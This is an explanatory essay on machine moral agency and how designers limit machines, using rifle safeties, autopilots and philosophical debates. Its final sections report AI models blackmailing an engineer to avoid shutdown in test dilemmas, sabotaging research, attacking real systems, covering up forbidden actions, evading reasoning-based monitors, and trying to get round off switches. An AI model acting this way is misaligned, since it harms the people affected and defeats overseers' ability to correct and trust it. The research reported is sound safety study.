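This makes moral agency depend partly on what the observer can see. A company could turn its software from a moral agent into a mere program by publishing the code. That seems wrong, because the software would still do the same things for the same reasons. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others. Even so, people investigating a death would want to see as much of the mechanism as they could.

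Neither the rifle safety nor an ordinary autopilot qualifies as an agent even on these terms. The safety interacts with the trigger, but it cannot change its own position or its rules. The autopilot is interactive, but it mostly changes state in response to readings and the pilot's selections, and its rules are fixed. On the CRJ jets, for example, the lower bank limit comes on automatically at a certain height, but the rule for switching it on never changes.

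Floridi and Sanders also treat morality as a threshold on whatever the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. How well this test works depends on the people who set the threshold. For a future, adaptable autopilot, the threshold might be |φ| ≤ 25°, where φ is the bank angle it commands. A single command for 26 degrees would then make the autopilot evil, even if the extra degree kept the aircraft from hitting a mountain.

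Floridi and Sanders accept that a mindless agent is not responsible for what it does, but they call it accountable, meaning only that it is the source of the good or harm. Véliz objects that calling someone a moral agent already means that they can be praised or blamed. She also worries that calling algorithms moral agents will let the people who made them avoid responsibility. Her worry is reasonable, and the label adds little to justify that risk, since an airline can ground a dangerous autopilot without settling whether it is a moral agent.

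### Whether the line is sharp

Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which have ethical considerations only in their design, from explicit ones, which reason about ethics. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think this distinction depends too much on looking inside machines, which may be too complex to understand. They define it instead by what a machine can do and what people expect of it.

In simplified notation, let A be all the actions open to a machine at a given moment. P is the set of actions that the machine treats as permitted, E the set that people find ethically acceptable, and D the set that would show the machine to be defective. The definitions assume that D and E never overlap, so a malfunction is never acceptable. A machine is implicitly ethical at that moment if:

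1. People regard all the actions in P as ethically equivalent.
2. Every action outside P would be a defect, so A \ P = D.
3. Every action in P is acceptable, so P ⊆ E.

A machine is explicitly ethical if:

1. Whenever it permits an action, it also permits every action that people regard as ethically equivalent.
2. Whenever it treats two actions as ethically equivalent, people find both acceptable or neither.
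3. At least one action is outside both E and D, so the machine can do wrong without being defective.

No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit agent. Suppose an explicit agent can take some action that is wrong but not a defect. If the machine were also implicit, any action that was not a defect would be in P, and everything in P would be in E, so the action would be both wrong and acceptable, which is a contradiction. The proof is sound, but the result follows almost immediately from the definitions, so it does not show that real machines divide neatly into these two kinds.

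A working rifle safety fits the implicit definition well because, while it is on, the only permitted outcome is that the trigger stays blocked. The autopilot fits if people regard every bank angle up to the limit as equally acceptable, though a frail passenger might not.

The A320 at Warsaw does not fit these definitions, which assume that D and E never overlap. Releasing the spoilers before the left landing gear compressed would have been a malfunction by Airbus's specification, but also the best thing the software could have done. The definitions therefore cannot describe a limit that does harm by working as specified.

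The definitions also make unpredictability a mark of explicit agency. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a cleaning robot that might push a toddler down the stairs. The robot is implicitly ethical if its maker can guarantee that it never will, but it may be explicitly ethical if people can only predict, from how it seems to reason, that it will generally avoid doing so. A better safety proof could therefore change the robot's classification from explicit to implicit without any change to the robot itself. People do not judge one another this way, since a woman is no less a moral agent because her friends are certain that she would never push a child down the stairs.

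Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, trace some of the confusion to the word "ethical". It can mean "in accordance with ethics", as opposed to unethical, or "concerned with ethics", as opposed to amoral. They propose calling a machine "ethically aligned" if it behaves acceptably, and asking separately whether it is capable of ethical reasoning. A car with seat belts can be aligned without reasoning about which safety features it should have. The rifle safety and the autopilot are aligned in the same way, at least in ordinary conditions.

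Cave and colleagues also find "agent" ambiguous. In computing it can mean anything that acts or processes information, while philosophers usually require intentional action. Some philosophers think a machine has intentions if describing it that way helps to predict what it will do. For example, a pilot may say that the autopilot "wants" to turn left, and this may be a useful prediction. But Cave and colleagues note that many philosophers would not base responsibility or rights on intentions of this kind.

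Cave and colleagues see ethical reasoning as a matter of degree. They imagine a machine that estimates patients' blood sugar from video and offers insulin when the estimate reaches a set level. Making the estimate is a hard factual problem, but the ethical part is trivial because the machine just applies a rule. The ethical problem is much harder for a robot that has to work out when protecting a patient's health outweighs respecting her wishes. On this scale, the autopilot resembles the insulin machine. Controlling an aircraft in gusty air is difficult, but the engineers have already decided how much weight to give comfort.

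The formal definitions and this scale can both be useful, because the definitions classify a machine at one moment and the scale compares the problems that machines solve. A single machine could apply a fixed rule in one situation and weigh competing duties in another. The scale probably has no sharp dividing line, but the rifle safety and the autopilot are so close to its simple end that it hardly matters where a line is drawn.

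### Values that nobody chose

One reason to deny that a machine is a moral agent is that its values came from its designers. According to Gudmunsen, a standard objection in machine ethics is that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Writers who make this objection argue that a condition excluding machines because someone designed them would fail to separate them from humans.

Philosophers have tested this objection with imaginary cases of manipulation. In one by Alfred Mele, scientists secretly give Beth, an easy-going philosopher, the values of her hard-working colleague Ann. Beth then works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so. In another, a being called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the person it becomes, Ernie, will do exactly what she wants 30 years later, even though he reasons well and acts on his own judgement.

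Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on what people are like, not on how they came to be that way, so Beth and Ernie could both be responsible. John Martin Fischer treats the cases differently because the scientists replaced values that Beth already had, whereas Ernie never had any others, so he thinks that Ernie can be responsible. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that ordinary robots can be responsible, because their goals and values are not authentically their own.

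Gudmunsen tries to explain why design might undermine responsibility when an ordinary upbringing does not. Gudmunsen proposes that someone is not responsible for an action if another agent's action is its "causal source", roughly the cause on which it most reliably depends. Parents influence their children but seldom determine most of what those children later do. Evolution also shapes people, but it is not an agent. Designers are agents, and they usually determine most of what their machines do.

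This implies that Beth would be responsible for her later actions if a freak electrical field had changed her values in exactly the same way, though she would think and feel just as she does after the scientists' interference. Gudmunsen accepts this, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much to Beth's responsibility whether a person or a field changed her.

A simpler answer is that people can reconsider the values they start with. A man whose father taught him to hunt can decide that killing animals for sport is wrong. Some of the values he uses to judge hunting also came from other people, so he is still not the ultimate author of his character, but his ability to reconsider gives others a reason to argue with him. An autopilot cannot reconsider whether 25 degrees is the right limit or whether passengers' comfort matters. The objection therefore shows that having a designer does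 not by itself prevent a machine from being a moral agent, but it does not show that a machine can be one if it cannot question the values its designers gave it.

### Who answers for a limit

Since neither device can answer for what it does, people have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with liability and blameworthiness, but one can exist without the others. For example, a company may owe compensation for an accident that nobody there could reasonably have prevented.

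If a rifle leaves the factory with a cracked safety catch, US law generally makes the manufacturer liable even if it took all reasonable care. But a manufacturer that tests its catches thoroughly and misses a defect deserves much less moral blame than one that never tests them.

People who choose a bad limit should answer for it, along with any managers who told them what to prioritise. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that when an implicit ethical agent violates an expectation, that is evidence of a defect, as when a toaster electrocutes someone. But a badly chosen limit may do exactly what its maker promised. In many US states, an injured person who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Uber's later decision to let its cars brake harder suggests that such an alternative existed before the Tempe crash.

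When someone has switched a limit off, responsibility depends on who did it and why. A hunter who climbs a fence with the safety off is mainly to blame if the rifle fires. If the safety is so stiff that most hunters leave it off, the designer shares the blame. In the Tempe crash, Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, so Volvo can hardly be blamed for its absence.

Courts and prosecutors do not always divide responsibility in this way. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but they charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed badly at her job, but she had not chosen the braking limits or decided that one person could monitor the car alone. Prosecutors did not charge the people who had made those decisions.

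The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andreas Matthias's argument that complex computers are creating a "responsibility gap", because people have less and less direct control over them. Rifle safeties and ordinary autopilots create no such gap, since people chose every limit, even if the company no longer knows who they were. Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a machine that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Johnson discusses a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways to do it, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She argues that they took a risk by releasing something they did not fully understand, and that their ignorance does not excuse them.

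## What follows when designers cannot foresee the situation

If Johnson is right that ignorance does not excuse designers, they need a way to prepare a machine for situations they cannot foresee. They could use it only in predictable places, or try to build it to identify on its own who might get hurt. Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 2000s, and companies that train AI systems now face a version of it.

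### Why fixed limits suit closed settings

A rifle's safety catch is either on or off, and its trigger is either pressed or not. That makes four combinations, and a gunmaker can decide what the rifle should do in each. Every further yes-or-no condition doubles the number, so 20 conditions give about a million combinations and 40 give about a trillion. Designers can cope by writing rules that each cover many combinations, but a rule may be wrong for a few that nobody thought to check, such as a fast landing on one wheel on a wet runway.

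Engineers can reduce the number of unforeseen situations by controlling the setting in which a machine operates. An autopilot flies through mostly empty sky, controllers keep other aircraft away from it, and a pilot can take over. A delivery robot on a pavement may meet toddlers, wheelchairs, dogs and roadworks in any combination, with nobody nearby to take over. Operational morality, in which designers decide acceptable behaviour in advance, therefore suits the autopilot better than the robot.

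### The argument for machines that weigh harms

Allen and colleagues argued in 2006 that machines in open settings would need what they called ethical subroutines. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers commonly find that they cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation. Hundreds of people at different companies build its parts, and there may be nobody who fully understands how those parts will respond together to new inputs.
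2. A machine that causes harm in ignorance may be blameless, but this does not protect the people it harms.
3. To minimise harm, the machine must therefore recognise the possible harmful consequences of its actions and choose between them accordingly.

They set aside whether such a machine would be a genuine moral agent. They saw the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

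The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third does not follow from them. A guard rail or a human supervisor might also protect people from a machine that is not programmed to take harm into account. The ethical subroutine would also add complexity, and engineers who cannot predict how the rest of the machine will respond to a new situation may not be able to predict how the subroutine will respond either. Allen and colleagues partly allow for this. They would want humans to intervene more in machines' decisions if clear limits emerge on people's ability to build or manage such machines.

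An example that Colin Allen and colleagues use to argue for moral machines supports human intervention at least as well. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it almost 2,000 miles from home. The card company's computer classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. He telephoned the company, and an employee removed the flag after hearing his explanation. Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. Many would probably want to be able to telephone a person, as Allen did.

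### Hard and soft constraints

An engineer might treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. Allen and colleagues note that a constraint can be specific, such as obeying the posted speed limit, or abstract, such as never harming a human being. It can also be hard, meaning the program never violates it, or soft, meaning the program may stretch it in pursuit of other goals. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which a more important duty can outweigh. "Hard" and "soft" here describe whether the program itself may make an exception, whereas on Airbus and Boeing aircraft they describe whether a pilot can overpower the machine.

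Suppose the designers of a self-driving car want gentle braking and cap the jerk at 5 m/s³, as Uber did before the Tempe crash. As a hard constraint, the cap applies whatever is in the road. As a soft constraint, it might cost the car 1 point for each m/s³ above the cap, while hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000 points. Braking with a jerk of 20 m/s³ then costs 15 points. If Δp is the amount by which hard braking lowers the estimated probability of hitting someone, the car brakes hard when

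1,000 × Δp > 15,

or whenever hard braking lowers the probability by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The soft constraint resolves this conflict because the designers foresaw it and chose sensible weights. But if the software mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag, it calculates Δp as zero and brakes gently. Allen and colleagues call the result of designing machines this way "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as the situations it meets fit the general constraints its designers predicted. A soft constraint makes the machine more flexible within those bounds but does not remove them.

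Allen and colleagues doubt that programming a complete ethical theory would avoid the problem, because philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and because any action has endless consequences, which no computer could add up. They also consider training a machine somewhat as people raise children, but point out that this method is not very reliable with children.

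Testing the result would be difficult too. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had earlier proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did in morally significant situations. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. It could therefore fail by being noticeably kinder than people are. The test's inventors also recognised that behaving like a human may be too low a standard.

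### Safety features and restricted settings

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) was the most direct challenge to this programme. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have long lived with dangerous machines without ever giving them moral reasoning. Manufacturers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and people do not use chainsaws in nurseries. Engineers can add a safety feature or restrict where a machine operates, and the two authors see no reason to treat robots differently.

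They apply the same reasoning to unpredictable machines. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes moves that its designers cannot predict. This is not a moral problem, because it can only place stones on a board. Unpredictability becomes dangerous only when people choose to put a machine where it can hurt someone.

A machine can also work in a life-or-death setting without making moral decisions. Corti, an AI system, analyzes the caller's speech and breathing during emergency calls to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack. The call handler receives the estimate and decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins compare robots in hospitals and care homes with a therapy dog, which trainers make sure is safe around elderly people without expecting it to reason about ethics.

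Their second objection is that talk of moral machines reduces ethics to safety. Ethics also concerns rights, freedom and what makes a good life, so a robot that only avoids hurting people should be called safe rather than moral. They worry that calling a robot moral encourages users to believe it cares about them, which may help to sell it. The worry is reasonable, since the word "trustworthy" had a similar effect on readers in Dorsch and Deroy's study.

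Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find an inconsistency in the case for moral machines. Supporters say that robots need ethics because nobody can predict what they will do, and that ethics will lead the public to trust them. People can trust an unpredictable friend because they have other reasons to believe in the friend's goodwill. Trust in a machine may be no more than reliance, and unpredictability removes most of the reasons to rely on it.

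Some supporters hope that moral machines would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with an example involving an ignition breathalyser. A couple have a few drinks at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car to escape, but it will not start because the breathalyser detects alcohol. One ethical theory might hold that nobody should drive after drinking, while another might allow it if driving away would save her life, unless she then crashed into someone else. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that designers who cannot say what the right action is are in no position to build a machine that enforces it.

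"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" proposes a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Academic research could continue, and machine ethicists would have to show that such robots are needed.

### Where safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept a good deal of this. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, and that so do most other machines. But they reject the choice between safety and morality as a false one, because a machine can be as safe as its makers can manage and still face a decision that safety does not settle. They describe three kinds of case:

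- Doing nothing would let someone come to harm. A safe robot will not push a person into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for all its patients.
- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take her medication when she has decided to refuse it.

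Even then, Formosa and Ryan want the machine to decide only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. It would be too slow, for example, when a self-driving car has to brake in half a second.

Formosa and Ryan also doubt that restricting the setting will always work. Robbins has since developed the idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone with a plate as a humanoid robot might. An enveloped self-driving car would need its own zone with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people would still have to rely on human drivers everywhere else, and those drivers may be more dangerous. A car could also break down inside the zone, or an animal could get in.

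They ask whether a car with a breathalyser that cannot consider the woman's danger is better than one that tries to. The example does seem to count more against the fixed limit than against a moral machine, since the fixed limit stranded her. But a car that reasoned well about ethics would have the same breath sample and no way of knowing that she was in danger. It could ask her, but any drunk driver could give the same answer. A designer could add an emergency override that starts the car once, holds it to a low speed and alerts the police. That would be another fixed rule, and a fairly good one, but the designer would have to think of the case beforehand.

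Formosa and Ryan's strongest example is the patient who refuses her medication. Making the robot safer would not help, and a rule of always deferring to patients, or never deferring, would be wrong for some of them. Their discussion of crashes is less convincing. They describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this maximises happiness. They classify the car as a simple explicit ethical agent, yet its designers decided in advance what it should do, much as an autopilot's designers choose a bank limit. A hospital can likewise write down how to share out scarce medicine before any robot has to do it. Weighing one person's safety against another's is a moral matter, but people can often do it months before the machine acts.

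Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the stronger argument wherever a human has time to decide or a barrier costs little, which is true of many machines. Formosa and Ryan also concede part of the point about trust, accepting that greater autonomy can make a machine harder to predict. Their example is a bomb that might not explode if it detects a child nearby. It is less predictable than an ordinary bomb, but most people would prefer it, because predictability is valuable mainly when the predicted behaviour is good.

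### Fixed restrictions and learned behaviour

Today's AI systems combine fixed limits with behaviour that nobody wrote down. A large language model, the program behind a chatbot such as Claude, learns most of its behaviour from huge amounts of text. Its developer then trains it further by giving it examples of good conduct and rewarding good responses. The developer can also add fixed restrictions, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a list of the tools the model may use. The filter resembles a rifle safety, but the trained behaviour has no close counterpart in a rifle or an ordinary autopilot.

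Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, compare two ways of getting acceptable behaviour from machines in situations their designers cannot foresee. Developers can try to give the machine explicit moral reasoning, which is called machine ethics, or they can pursue value alignment, in which the machine mostly learns from people's feedback, often without representing any moral principle. Because people disagree about ethics, developers may hope to avoid choosing a moral theory by having the machine reflect what people collectively want. Baum and Slavkovik argue that someone still has to make moral choices about whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

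Given the same facts and the same judgements about them, a program's decision can still depend on how it combines those judgements. For example, a program might have to decide whether to remove a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl burned by napalm. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and respects the public's access to an image in the public domain, but fails to protect her dignity. Removal therefore has one consideration in its favour and leaving it up has two. If the program permits any option with at least two points in its favour, it may only leave the picture up. If any point against an option rules it out, the program may neither remove the picture nor leave it up. Other people can inspect such a rule when a programmer has written it, whereas a trained model may contain something equivalent that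 nobody has seen.

Learning from people's judgements can also produce odd results. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, Allen discussed Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that gave moral verdicts on situations typed in by the public. It had been trained on examples that included human judgements. Users found that it labelled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if it saved enough people. Allen has held since 2000 that neither programmed principles nor learning is enough alone, and that a good system would combine quick learned responses with some capacity to reflect on them.

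*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* compares Moor's categories with the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that places stricter duties on riskier systems. A developer's changes can move a system from one risk level to another, which Moor's scheme does not track. The paper proposes also rating systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability. An airliner's autopilot would rate as complex but predictable, while a language model that acts on its own would rate as complex, autonomous and hard to predict. The ratings would help regulators focus on the right machines, but the paper does not specify how unpredictable a system must be before a stricter duty applies.

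European law also partly answers Allen and colleagues' worry about blamelessness. A revised directive on product liability, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes companies liable for defective digital products even if they were not at fault. It also makes it easier for victims to prove that a complex technology caused their injury. These rules help people after a machine has harmed them, but they prevent harm only if the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful.

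### Training on cases and training on reasons

An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, bears on whether designers can prepare a system for situations they have not listed. In 2025 its researchers had reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model processes a company's emails, which show that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer.

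*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures in the Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training. Almost all of the safety examples Anthropic used were ordinary conversations. They did not cover a model that uses tools and acts on its own, and good behaviour in conversation did not reliably carry over to that setting. This is similar to bounded morality, except that the bounds came from the training examples rather than a list of constraints.

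The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often in test scenarios it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22 per cent |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15 per cent |
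| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3 per cent |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1 per cent |
| Conversations in which it advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1 per cent |

Training a model on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the test, made surprisingly little difference until the examples included reasons. Training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as the best set of these examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

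Training a model on cases like those in a test can make it look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. A gunmaker could make the same mistake by adjusting a safety until it passed one standard drop test and never dropping the rifle at another angle.

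Claude drafted each reply in the advice conversations and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training. So the ethical subject matter was not enough by itself, and the quality of the reasoning, or at least its agreement with the constitution, seems to have mattered a great deal.

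In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. Such improvements lasted through later training from rewards.

These results give some support to Allen and colleagues. Nobody can list every situation an AI system will meet, and training on reasons prepared the model for unlisted situations better than training on correct actions alone. But the tests covered a limited set of scenarios on fairly small models from one company, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of the methods worked. They also say that a perfect score would not guarantee safety. A misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour is weak evidence of how often a model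 would misbehave in ordinary use, where such situations may be rarer but the number of conversations is enormous.

The experiments do not settle whether Claude is a moral agent. They show that training a model to give good reasons changes what it does, which is not possible with an autopilot, but not that the model acts because it accepts those reasons. The reasons in the training data were explanations addressed to users, not a record of what went on inside the model. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". No rate of misbehaviour, however low, would persuade critics such as Véliz, who hold that a moral agent must be able to feel.

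Later work at the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which some kinds of training carried over much better than others. Developers therefore should not assume that a new kind of training will carry over until someone has tested it in unfamiliar situations.

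Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

Developers consequently have good reason to keep fixed restrictions around a trained model, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would advise. A model that cannot send messages cannot blackmail an engineer, whatever it learned in training, but it also cannot answer customers' emails, which companies want models to do. A restriction on a capable model may also be less secure than a rifle's safety catch. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* cites a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an off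 switch has to withstand a learning system's attempts to get around it. A rifle safety only has to withstand wear, dirt and accidents such as a branch catching on the trigger, and none of these adapts to get around it.
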